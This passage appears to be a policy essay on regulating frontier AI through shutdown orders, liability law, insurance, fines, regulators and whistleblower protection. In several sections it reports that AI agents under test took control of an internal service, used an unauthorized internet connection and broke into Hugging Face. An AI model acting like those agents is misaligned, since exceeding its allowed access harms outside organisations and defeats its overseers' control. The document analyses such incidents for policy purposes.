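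The free speech claim seems strongest when a developer wants to publish a model's weights, especially alongside research explaining how they work. It is weaker when the government restricts a hosted model because the model can break into computers, since the concern is what the model does rather than the ideas it expresses. It is weaker still for a model that a company uses only internally.

Delayed court review would make any order more vulnerable to a free speech challenge. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing law partly because it did not guarantee a prompt decision by a judge. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer immediately challenge section 8 or the Secretary's authority on constitutional grounds. It is less clear whether a developer could immediately challenge a particular provisional order on free speech grounds. Early court review would reduce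 this legal risk and the risk of political misuse.

### Copies that an order can't reach

A developer can turn off a model that runs on its own computers if it knows where every copy is, which OpenAI did not know in July. But an order to stop a model does little once outsiders have copied the weights. The FRONTIER Act's rule on modified models would not bind a stranger who downloaded a model before the order and then retrained it, unless that person was working with the developer. Officials also could not identify most of the people who had a copy.

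The government can act on open-weight models only before release. A 30-day review with the power to hold a release would be most valuable for these models, and it should apply only to those substantially more dangerous than what anyone can already download. Officials can let developers release hosted models first, as long as they can get a model switched off within hours.

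## Liability and insurance

A shutdown order works only if an official notices the danger in time, but liability can work even if no official does. A developer that expects to pay for the harm its models cause has a financial reason to prevent that harm, even when no regulator is watching and no statute specifies the right precaution. The company's engineers also know the model better than any official does, and the threat of a lawsuit gives the company a reason to use that knowledge.

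The Trump administration prefers relying on existing liability law to writing new safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, think this would work better. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may not be strong enough. Few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent causes damage, or how careful its developer has to be.

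### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Under a negligence rule, a company is liable for harm its model causes, including deaths, only if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent (the Hand formula).

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. American courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, that stay risky even when done carefully. No American court appears to have applied it to training or running an AI model.

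Product liability makes sellers pay for injuries from defective products. In many states, a victim who blames a product's design has to show that a safer design was practical. This is close to proving negligence, although lawyers often call product liability strict. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product or a service. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a mother sued over the death of her teenage son, who had used the company's chatbot. The court let a product liability claim go ahead, and UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* presents the case as part of a trend.

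The liability rule can affect whether a developer releases a model. A model might earn its developer $50 million a year and, even with every reasonable precaution, cause $80 million a year in expected harm. Under negligence, the developer keeps its $50 million and the victims bear the losses. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $30 million a year, so it would withdraw the model. That is a good result unless the model also brings its users large benefits that the developer can't charge for. If those benefits were worth $100 million a year, withdrawing the model would leave society worse off.

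### When a criminal misuses a model

Suppose someone uses a model to plan an attack with a pathogen, and the victims' families sue the developer for negligence. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that its safeguards were unreasonably weak, that the weakness caused the deaths, and that such an attack was foreseeable.

Courts are often reluctant to make one party pay for another's deliberate crime, but they sometimes do so if the crime was foreseeable. Here the developer's own documents would help the families. A company can hardly claim surprise if its safety framework lists biological attacks as a danger and its test report shows that the model crossed the threshold. Because test results can be used as evidence in this way, a company that fears lawsuits has a reason not to test, so liability works better alongside a legal duty to test.

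Causation is harder to prove. In most American civil cases, the families would have to show that the attack would more likely than not have failed without the model. If 2% of such attackers succeed without the model and 3% succeed with it, only one in three successful attacks that used the model would have failed without it. The families would lose, even though the model raised the attackers' chance of success by half. A developer whose model less than doubles an attacker's chance of success might never have to pay damages.

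Courts could instead make the developer pay a third of the damages. Some already award partial damages when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of survival. But the families would still need evidence of what the model contributed. The attacker may be dead, and the developer holds the records of his conversations with the model. If he used a downloaded model, there may be no records.

Under strict liability, the families would not have to prove that the safeguards were weak, but they would still have to prove causation. Developers would also have to pay for some crimes that no reasonable safeguard could have stopped. That seems hard to justify for a general tool that almost all other users use harmlessly, and easier to justify for a model that its developer knows can guide a novice through making a pathogen.

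### When a model causes harm by itself

Causation is usually simpler when a model does the damage itself, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face would also have a fairly strong argument that OpenAI was careless, because it restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken control of an internal service.

Even so, Hugging Face could have trouble winning damages. Many courts don't let a negligence plaintiff recover purely financial losses, such as the cost of staff time, without physical injury or property damage. The main federal hacking law covers intentional break-ins, but nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted its agents to attack anyone. Product liability also fits poorly, because OpenAI was running the models itself and had never sold some of them.

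To close these gaps, a 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made developers strictly liable when a model injured someone who wasn't using it, if the same conduct by a person would have been negligent or criminal. Under the bill, a court would have judged the break-in as if a human employee had done it, without having to decide what a reasonable test environment looks like.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a federal bill that would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley's call for new rules puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*). On October 7, Representative Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for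 Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (press release, Targeted News Service). It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties have the best claim to such help because they never chose to use the model and could not negotiate protection in a contract.

These bills still have to divide responsibility between the developer and the customer that deploys the model. If a bank gives an agent unlimited access to its payment system and the agent sends money to the wrong accounts, both the bank's decision and the model's training contributed to the loss. Some state bills would make developers and deployers jointly liable, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*. This protects victims because they can collect from whichever company has money. However, it makes a careful developer pay for a reckless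 customer unless the developer can recover the money from that customer afterward.

### Harm that a company can't afford to pay for

The biggest weakness of liability is that a company can't pay more than it has. If its model has a yearly probability p of causing harm H, society's expected loss is p × H. But if the company's assets are A, it expects to pay at most

p × min(H, A).

A company can't pay more in damages than it is worth, so a company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion in harm would bear at most a tenth of it. If the chance of such a disaster is 1 in 10,000 per year, the expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company's expected payment is at most $10 million. A safeguard that halves the risk is therefore worth $50 million a year to society, but under strict liability it saves the company at most $5 million.

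Negligence can work better here, as the economist Steven Shavell showed in a 1986 paper on defendants who can't pay in full. A company that takes reasonable care owes nothing after an accident, so installing the safeguard saves it the whole $10 million. If the safeguard costs $8 million a year, the company would buy it under negligence but not under strict liability. At $20 million, the company wouldn't buy it under either rule, although the benefit to society is still more than twice the cost. Negligence also works better only if a court correctly recognizes that a careful developer would have installed the safeguard.

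The true share could be much less than a tenth. Most of an AI company's market value comes from expected future profits, and a disaster would wipe out many of them. If victims could collect only $20 billion, the company would pay for 2% of the harm. If the disaster killed everyone, the company would pay nothing, because no one would be left to sue.

A few technology companies are worth several trillion dollars and could in principle pay all of the damages, but they can put their AI business in a subsidiary that owns much less. In some circumstances, SB 1047 would have directed courts to disregard a corporate structure that a developer had set up to avoid liability. Later bills could usefully include the same provision.

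This problem doesn't arise for smaller harms. The $100 billion company would face the full cost of a $5 billion cyberattack, so liability could give it a good reason to prevent one.

### Punitive damages for near-catastrophes

In a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argued that courts should award punitive damages when a model causes a limited accident that reveals a risk of uninsurable harm. The damages would reflect the larger risk, because the developer would be unable to pay for the larger harm if it occurred.

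The company with a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in harm would leave $900 billion of that harm unpaid, so the expected unpaid harm is $900 billion ÷ 10,000, or $90 million a year. Suppose the same flaw also has a 1-in-10 chance each year of causing an accident with $5 million in damage. If courts added $900 million in punitive damages to each such accident, the company's expected costs would rise by $900 million ÷ 10, enough to cover the unpaid $90 million.

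The Hugging Face break-in looks like the kind of accident Weil has in mind. The known damage was modest, but it showed that a leading developer could lose track of hundreds of capable agents.

The proposal addresses the limited-assets problem without requiring anyone to set aside $1 trillion, but it would need large changes in the law. Most states reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court also indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in this example they are 180 times as large.

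Courts would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. If experts could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way, the right award could be anything from $9 million to $90 billion. A company facing such awards would have a strong reason to hide small accidents, so the system would need mandatory reporting. The system would do nothing if the first serious accident were also the catastrophe.

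A legislature could adopt a cruder version by setting fixed extra damages for specific warning signs, such as a model's unauthorized access to someone else's systems. The amounts would be somewhat arbitrary, but developers could plan for them and juries wouldn't have to invent a probability.

### Compulsory insurance and shared funds

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance in proportion to how dangerous their models could be. This raises how much victims can collect. Insurers can also inspect the company, charge more for weak safeguards and refuse to cover a reckless launch. If the law bars uninsured developers from operating, insurers in effect become licensing authorities, although they are unelected and mainly interested in avoiding claims.

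Insurance can't cover the largest disasters. American property and casualty insurers together have somewhat more than $1 trillion in capital to absorb all their losses, including those from hurricanes, fires and car crashes. If a company worth $100 billion were required to carry $50 billion in coverage, and insurers were willing to sell it, the company could pay for 15% of a $1 trillion disaster instead of 10%.

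Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, each large American nuclear plant carries $500 million in private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide how to handle further losses. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, around ten times the American cap.

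A fund like this gives companies a stake in one another's safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators created a body to inspect each other's plants, and its ratings affect what owners pay to insure their property. If five AI developers each promised up to $20 billion toward damage that any of the others caused, each would have a good reason to object if a rival ran dangerous tests on an insecure network.

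But the fund should pay only after the responsible company has used up its insurance and assets. Otherwise careful developers would subsidize careless ones, who would then have less reason to improve. A liability cap like the nuclear one would also be a mistake for AI, because it would limit what a company must pay to less than its assets could cover. Congress accepted a cap in 1957 to persuade private companies to build reactors, but AI developers have needed no such encouragement.

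### What insurers offered and excluded in 2025 and 2026

Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Berkley's exclusion would have applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time.

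In 2025, Armilla began selling policies, backed by Lloyd's of London insurers, that pay when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The AI Underwriting Company, a startup launched the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with its own safety standard and audits. These products mostly suit businesses that use AI.

The companies that train frontier models have found it harder to get enough insurance. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would pay for 0.03% of a $1 trillion disaster.

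Insurers mainly fear that one flaw could produce thousands of claims at once. For example, an insurer might sell 10,000 policies, each paying up to $1 million, with a 1% yearly chance of a claim. If claims are independent, it can expect about 100 a year, totaling up to about $100 million, and set premiums accordingly. If all 10,000 customers use the same model and one fault affects them all, the insurer could owe $10 billion.

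Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject insurers' requests for exclusions quickly, and government buyers to require frontier developers to carry explicit cover for AI risks. Two contributors to their paper work for the AI Underwriting Company, which would benefit. Still, the recommendation is sensible, because when a policy doesn't mention AI, no one knows what it covers until a court interprets it, and in the meantime the insurer has little reason to check the customer's precautions.

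### Whether liability made other industries more careful

Research from other industries suggests that liability leads companies to take more precautions, though the effect is often moderate. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) studied a state that stopped paying for leaks from underground fuel tanks, so owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for riskier tanks. The change reduced leaks by more than 20%.

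Two studies directly examine companies that can avoid paying. In 1998, the Supreme Court made it harder to hold some parent companies responsible for their subsidiaries' pollution. Pat Akey and Ian Appel (2021) found that the affected subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because they spent less on pollution control. Judson Boomhower (2019) studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to post a bond or other security, and found that environmental results improved substantially among small producers, which were the most likely to escape their debts through bankruptcy.

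Insurance can also make people less careful. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) found that traffic deaths rose as more American drivers became insured, and that no-fault laws, which limit drivers' liability, raised deaths by about 6%. The evidence from medical malpractice is mixed. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that patient safety gradually worsened in five states that capped malpractice damages, while Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena found no decline in the quality of care after such caps.

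Most of these accidents are common enough for insurers to learn which precautions work and for companies to expect a claim sooner or later. Neither is true of an AI catastrophe, which no company has yet caused. The studies therefore give much more support to using liability against fairly frequent harms, such as smaller cyberattacks by AI agents, than to relying on it to prevent a catastrophe. The Texas study does suggest that it is worth requiring companies to prove they can pay claims where the sums are realistic.

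### The AI LEAD Act and other American proposals

The *AI LEAD Act*, which US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. It would reach far beyond frontier models. The sponsors' summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, defines an AI system to include any software that uses machine learning or similar methods to make or assist with predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions.

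Proposed federal legislation would let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue within four years, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. A developer could be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. A company that deploys someone else's system could also be liable if it substantially changed or deliberately misused the system.

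The bill would apply to lawsuits filed after enactment even if the harm came earlier. That could compensate existing victims, but it can't change how careful companies were before the bill passed, and Barnes & Thornburg warns that applying it retroactively raises concerns about fairness and due process. The bill would help most with injuries to identifiable users and would do little to help prove that a terrorist attack depended on a model's assistance.

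Some proposals rely on a duty of care instead. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft from March 2026 would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators also wanted a duty of care for AI companies in a separate draft in September.

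New Jersey's A5607 is stricter. A chatbot provider could be liable for injuring a user even if it took all reasonable care and didn't supply the chatbot to the user directly, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026). Three consumer and privacy groups wrote the model bill that A5607 is based on. Because the provider's duty is to users, the bill wouldn't clearly help someone whom a user attacked with the help of a chatbot's advice.

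SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have given victims no new right to sue. The state attorney general could have sued a developer for violating its duties and sought damages, punitive damages and court orders. One public official is less likely than thousands of private lawyers to bring weak cases, and can sue over an imminent danger before anyone is hurt. But a cautious or politically friendly attorney general might never sue, so it was sensible to leave victims' existing rights in place.

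### Europe's two directives

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

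The EU's revised Product Liability Directive has become law and covers products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes producers liable for harm from defects, however careful the producers were. One of the main exceptions is for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can limit that defense.

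The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and, if the company refuses, presume that its product was defective. Where technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, a victim may only have to show that a defect or its causal role is likely. A criminal's involvement doesn't reduce the producer's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm. These rules would help the families in the pathogen case considerably, but the families would still have to establish how much resistance to misuse the public is entitled to expect from an AI model.

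Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use exclusively for work. A company in Hugging Face's position could not claim. The directive also would not normally cover a research model that a developer never put on the market.

| Law or proposal | Who could sue | What they would have to show | Status in December 2026 |
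|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Individuals, state attorneys general, US attorney general | Careless design, poor warnings, broken warranty or dangerous defect | Bill, not law |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Not specified in the senators' summary | Hacking by an AI agent | Bill, not law |
| CLAIM Act | People harmed by AI agents | Still in draft | Discussion draft |
| New Jersey A5607 | Harmed users | Injury from a chatbot, even without carelessness | Bill, in committee |
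| SB 1047 | State attorney general | Violation of the developer's duties | Vetoed in 2024 |
| EU AI Liability Directive | People harmed by AI | Fault, with help from presumptions | Withdrawn |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Individuals | Defect, harm and a causal link, with help from presumptions | Law; covers products marketed from December 9, 2026 |

### Protection from lawsuits in return for audits

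Some legislators would offer developers a safe harbor, which reduces their liability if they accept other duties. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls ordinary liability a "stick" and immunity a "carrot" that a company earns through measures such as outside audits and disclosure.

States have taken different approaches to limiting AI developers' liability. MultiState notes that some offer safe harbors to companies that follow risk management practices such as those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The original version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers immunity from civil suits. Illinois's SB 3444, a 2026 bill, would shield a frontier developer from liability for mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety and transparency reports.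 The bill, which OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed, has not become law.

There is a serious case for a safe harbor. A jury that knows a disaster happened may think the developer obviously should have prevented it, even if experts had reasonably judged the model safe. A company that fears such a verdict may write less down, share less with auditors, or keep a useful model off the market. In the 1980s, lawsuits drove several American companies out of making vaccines, so Congress moved most claims to a compensation fund paid for by a tax on each dose. A company might also accept voluntary audits much more readily if passing one protected it in court.

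Anthropic takes the opposite position in its federal framework. It argues that compliance with a federal system should not by itself give a developer immunity, a safe harbor or even a presumption against liability under state law. The position is notable because Anthropic would benefit from such protection. Anthropic also has the stronger argument for now, because a safe harbor is only as good as the standard a company has to meet. The imaginary company whose content filter was defeated by testers in an afternoon would pass a compliance audit. Under a safe harbor based on that audit, it would owe its victims nothing unless the law made an exception for reckless conduct.

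Ordinary negligence law already gives careful developers some protection. A developer can cite its compliance with regulations as evidence of reasonable care, but a court may still find that the regulations required too little. Developers therefore have a reason to fix dangers that they know about but regulators have missed. Full immunity removes that reason in the cases where regulators most need developers' help.

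If legislators want to reward audits, they could limit the protection to punitive damages and make it depend on an adequacy assessment. A developer that had concealed test results from its assessor would lose the protection. Victims could still collect compensation, but a company that had done what independent experts recommended wouldn't face punitive damages as well.

### Immunity for licensed assessors

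The FRONTIER Act contains no comparable shield for developers, and it would preserve generally applicable state laws that don't target AI developers. But it would give near-total immunity to independent verification organizations (IVOs), the licensed bodies that assess very large developers. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, nobody could sue an IVO over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed, provided it held a license at the time.

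The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects makers of emergency vaccines and drugs. A victim would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the IVO had acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of an obvious risk that made harm highly likely to outweigh any benefit. An IVO that had followed its legal obligations and the government's guidance could not meet that definition.

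Victims also couldn't demand the IVO's documents until a court had ruled on any motion to dismiss, although they would need those documents to show what the IVO knew. If nobody was killed or seriously injured, a city that lost $5 billion of equipment in a cyberattack could recover nothing from the IVO, even if the IVO had lied in its report.

The effect on an IVO's care is probably smaller than these terms suggest, because IVOs have so little money. Without immunity, an IVO with $50 million in assets and a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of sharing the blame for a disaster would expect to pay at most $5,000 a year. Losing one big client would cost it thousands of times as much. Liability would matter more for lesser harms, which are more likely. If the yearly chance were 1 in 200, the expected payment would be $250,000, which is enough to influence how many testers the IVO hires.

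An IVO could also lose its license for verifying an inadequately safe model, which is a more serious threat and doesn't require a disaster to happen first. But this threat depends on the government checking IVOs' work and being willing to shut one down when there may be only two or three. A private lawsuit doesn't require the government to admit that it licensed the wrong firm.

Immunity has a purpose, because lawyers would sue everyone involved after a catastrophe, and few firms would accept that risk for an assessment fee. Too much liability could delay the assessments, which can't start without a licensed IVO. Fear of lawsuits can also lead professionals to do work that mainly protects themselves. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found that US military hospitals spent about 5% less on inpatient care for patients who had no right to sue, with no measurable harm to their health. But a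 hospital sees its mistakes fairly quickly, while an IVO could do poor work for years before anyone noticed.

The FRONTIER Act's immunity depends only on having a license. Brundage and colleagues recommend a narrower protection for auditors, which would depend on their following established good practice and would not leave a liability gap. Congress could instead let victims, including those who lost only property, sue an IVO for gross negligence, and cap the damages at perhaps ten times the yearly fee the developer pays it. An IVO that earned $10 million a year from a client would risk at most $100 million, which insurers might be willing to cover. Insurers would then have their own reason to check whether the IVO had tested the model properly.

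## Enforcement, whistleblowers and the division of authority

Lawsuits over AI disasters mostly begin after someone is harmed. A government can fine a developer for breaking a safety rule even if no one is harmed, but the threat of a fine changes the developer's behavior only if officials are likely to notice the violation and the fine is large enough to matter.

### When breaking a rule costs less than following it

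In a 1968 paper, the economist Gary Becker treated a penalty as a kind of price. If a company gains G by breaking a rule and has a probability p of paying a fine F, then a company that cares only about money will obey when

p × F > G.

Suppose a developer has promised in its safety framework to spend 30 days testing whether each new model can help with biological weapons. A rival is about to launch, and skipping the tests would be worth $50 million to the developer.

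New York's RAISE Act allows a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, so the developer would come out $49 million ahead even if it were certain to be fined. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that later violations can cost up to $3 million each in New York and Illinois, and that officials may be able to penalize several violations on the same day. At the maximum fines, officials would have to prove 18 violations to cancel the $50 million gain.

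The FRONTIER Act, still a bill, would cap fines at $1 million per violation and count each day as a new violation. A developer that launched before running a required test and then took 30 days to run it would owe at most $30 million. A developer that never ran the test and lost in court after 200 days could owe $200 million. Daily fines therefore work better against a company that keeps breaking a rule than against one that breaks it for a few weeks around a launch, when doing so is most valuable.

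The EU's maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine in this example | Chance of paying that would cancel a $50 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | None is high enough |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), 30-day violation | $30 million | None is high enough |
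| FRONTIER Act (bill), 200-day violation | $200 million | 1 in 4 |
| EU AI Act, $1 billion in revenue | $30 million | None is high enough |
| EU AI Act, $20 billion in revenue | $600 million | 1 in 12 |

Actual fines are usually well below the maximum. But companies also worry about their reputations, and under the FRONTIER Act the attorney general could ask a court to order compliance. If the court made the developer withdraw its model until it had finished the test, most of the $50 million would disappear.

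Raising the maximum penalty in New York would help, but it would also give developers another reason to keep their promises vague, so it should come with minimum requirements for frameworks.

The FRONTIER Act's list of finable violations also has gaps. A very large developer would face no fine for destroying the records behind an outside assessment or for refusing to show Commerce the unredacted version, although the attorney general could seek a court order. This looks like a drafting mistake, and Congress could correct it by adding two provisions to the list.

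### Who would catch a violation

The FRONTIER Act text before the U.S. House of Representatives would assign most of this work to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official without Senate confirmation or a fixed term, and could presumably dismiss them at any time.

The bill appropriates no money for the office. It lets the Under Secretary charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of a public registry. The Under Secretary would have no subpoena power and couldn't sue. The US attorney general could sue, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive reports. A federal lawsuit would suspend a state's case over the same violations, so a lenient federal settlement might end the state's case as well.

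The Commerce Department has a conflict of interest too, because much of its work is promoting American business. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because the same agency promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. An Under Secretary who wanted to enforce the law strictly could have trouble doing so under a Secretary who did not.

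Congress may no longer be able to protect the official from dismissal, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 against such protections for agency officials. It could still require the Senate to confirm the official, require a public explanation for any dismissal, and provide a budget. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by the same sponsors, would have given CAISI, the government's AI testing center, $100 million a year and moved it out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is not a regulator. The FRONTIER Act contains neither provision. If five very large developers split the $100 million, each would pay $20 million a year, about 0.6% of the minimum AI spending that puts a company in that tier.

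Even a weak federal office might do some things better than a state. Bullock argues that Commerce has decades of experience writing detailed technical rules, which no state agency can match. He points out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a minimal framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one. New York's new office can write some rules, but it belongs to a financial regulator that knows far more about banks than about AI.

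The EU AI Office has stronger legal powers. It can demand documents, require access to a model and appoint outside experts to evaluate it. A developer that refuses risks the same 3% fine as one that breaks a safety rule. In 2025 the office had more than 125 staff, but they covered everything from research funding to general-purpose models. The office is part of the European Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States, so trade concerns may make officials hesitate to fine an American company.

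| Body | Who controls it | Resources | Power to demand documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary for AI Security (FRONTIER Act, bill) | Commerce Secretary | No appropriation; fees for the registry only | Unredacted assessments, but no subpoenas |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its work | Documents and access to models, with fines for refusal |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Commissioners, whom the president can dismiss | More than 1,000 staff, for all consumer protection and competition work | Subpoenas that courts can enforce |

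### The first investigations

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no special authority over frontier AI, but it can act against any company that deceives consumers or treats them unfairly. On September 30, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the FTC would investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. Technology leaders had signed an agreement on self-regulation at the White House the day before.

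The FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic by October 15, Curi reported in *Scoop* (2026). It sought internal records on safety incidents, privacy policies and the risks of autonomous AI, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (2026). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

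A company that publishes a safety framework and secretly ignores it has probably deceived its customers, so the FTC can enforce some safety promises without a new law. The agency would have a much harder case against a company that honestly described a weak safeguard, because it would have to prove unfairness. That requires substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits. The summer's known victims were mostly organizations whose systems AI agents had entered, so harm to consumers is less obvious.

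The FTC also usually can't fine a company the first time it breaks the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. The agency normally obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and seeks fines if the company violates it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a 2012 privacy order. The developer with the $50 million delay would probably pay no fine for a first violation, though an order could require outside audits for many years.

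The European Commission's inquiry is the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the break-ins, including whether they affected any organizations in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

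Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place "in real world conditions". The agents reached the real world, but neither company meant to test them there. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

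The Commission's case against OpenAI looks somewhat stronger because GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the company sells, took part in the attack on Hugging Face. But the attack ended about three weeks before August 2, when the Commission gained the power to issue fines. The duties already applied, so OpenAI may have to argue that the new power doesn't cover earlier conduct. If the Commission loses on either point, Europe will have strong penalties that don't apply to some of the most dangerous work developers do.

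### Employees who report dangers

Outsiders learned about the warning signs that preceded the Hugging Face break-in from OpenAI's own report, weeks after the attack. An employee could have told a regulator about them in June.

Employees are often the people who expose corporate wrongdoing. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. Employees exposed fraud much more often in healthcare, where the law often entitles them to a share of the money the government recovers.

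Even a moderate increase in the chance of detection can make a fine effective. If the EU had a 1-in-20 chance of catching and fining the $20 billion developer, the company would expect to pay $30 million, which is less than the $50 million it gains. If protecting whistleblowers raised that chance to 1 in 4, the company would expect to pay $150 million.

SB 53 protects employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to California's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their being punished, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would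 have done the same without the report.

The main weakness of SB 53's special whistleblower protection is that it covers only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A data center technician who noticed agents using an unauthorized internet connection might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would protect the technician for reporting a suspected violation, but the connection may not have violated any law.

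The Great American AI Act draft would forbid AI companies to retaliate against employees who report violations of federal AI law. Bullock objects that the draft would not protect an employee who reports a serious danger that breaks no law, and that state laws already protect most reports of violations. This is a strong objection, because a developer can lawfully do many dangerous things while the rules are so limited. Bullock prefers Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that covers such dangers.

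Representative Trahan's office signaled that it might fix the problem, but the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft seven weeks later, contains no whistleblower protection. This omission is unusual, since CSIS found such protection in most of the frontier AI frameworks it compared. The bill does create a confidential channel through which any member of the public can report an incident. An OpenAI engineer could use it, but the bill would not stop the company from firing the engineer for doing so. The Under Secretary must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, including the engineer's.

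Whistleblowers could expose trade secrets or security details, or raise the alarm over something they misunderstand. Congress could reduce these risks by protecting only employees who reasonably believe what they report and who report it to a designated agency with secure facilities. It should also void contracts that penalize such reports. Under OpenAI's exit agreements until 2024, departing employees could lose their vested shares if they refused to promise never to criticize the company. An employee with several million dollars in shares needs more than a rule against dismissal, and a reward paid out of fines might help.

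### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

Congress can override state law with federal law, which is called preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year pause on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House then asked Congress in March 2026 to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", according to Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* supports the general plan but notes that the White House did not ask for transparency, safety testing or whistleblower protection.

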